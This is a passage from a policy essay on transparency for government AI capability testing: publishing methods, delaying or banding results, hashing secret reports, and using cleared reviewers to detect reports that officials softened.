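A facility can publish its methods while withholding its tasks. For a cyber test, it would publish the number of tasks and runs, the token limit, the scoring rule, the state of the safeguards and a few retired tasks. Readers could then spot a low token limit or a strange scoring rule, though they would have to trust that the hidden tasks were well made.

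A facility can publish results in broad bands or after a delay. Reporting that a model "completed a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours" warns a utility without telling anyone how to carry out the attack. If a test uncovers a flaw in widely used software, the facility can delay publication until the supplier has fixed it. Waiting makes less sense when a model's weights are about to become public, because defenders need the warning before everyone has the model.

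The facility can also make later tampering detectable. On the day the testers finish a secret report, they publish its *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the full text. Nobody can realistically recover the report from the hash, but changing one word of the report changes the hash. If Congress obtains the report two years later, its staff can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This can't expose changes that officials demanded before the testers finished.

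For that, the best option is probably inspection by reviewers with security clearances, who can read the tasks, the records and every draft. The reviewers should choose which reports to inspect. If officials had softened 4 of a year's 40 reports, reviewers who picked 10 at random would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the 4. They would also need the right to publish a verdict and to list the kinds of evidence they can't discuss, as METR did for its study of Anthropic's research. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

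Cleared reviewers still depend on the government, and an administration that disliked their verdict might revoke their clearances. Fixed terms and appointment by Congress or a court would make that harder. A facility without classified work can get much of the same benefit sooner by inviting another country's institute to read its records.
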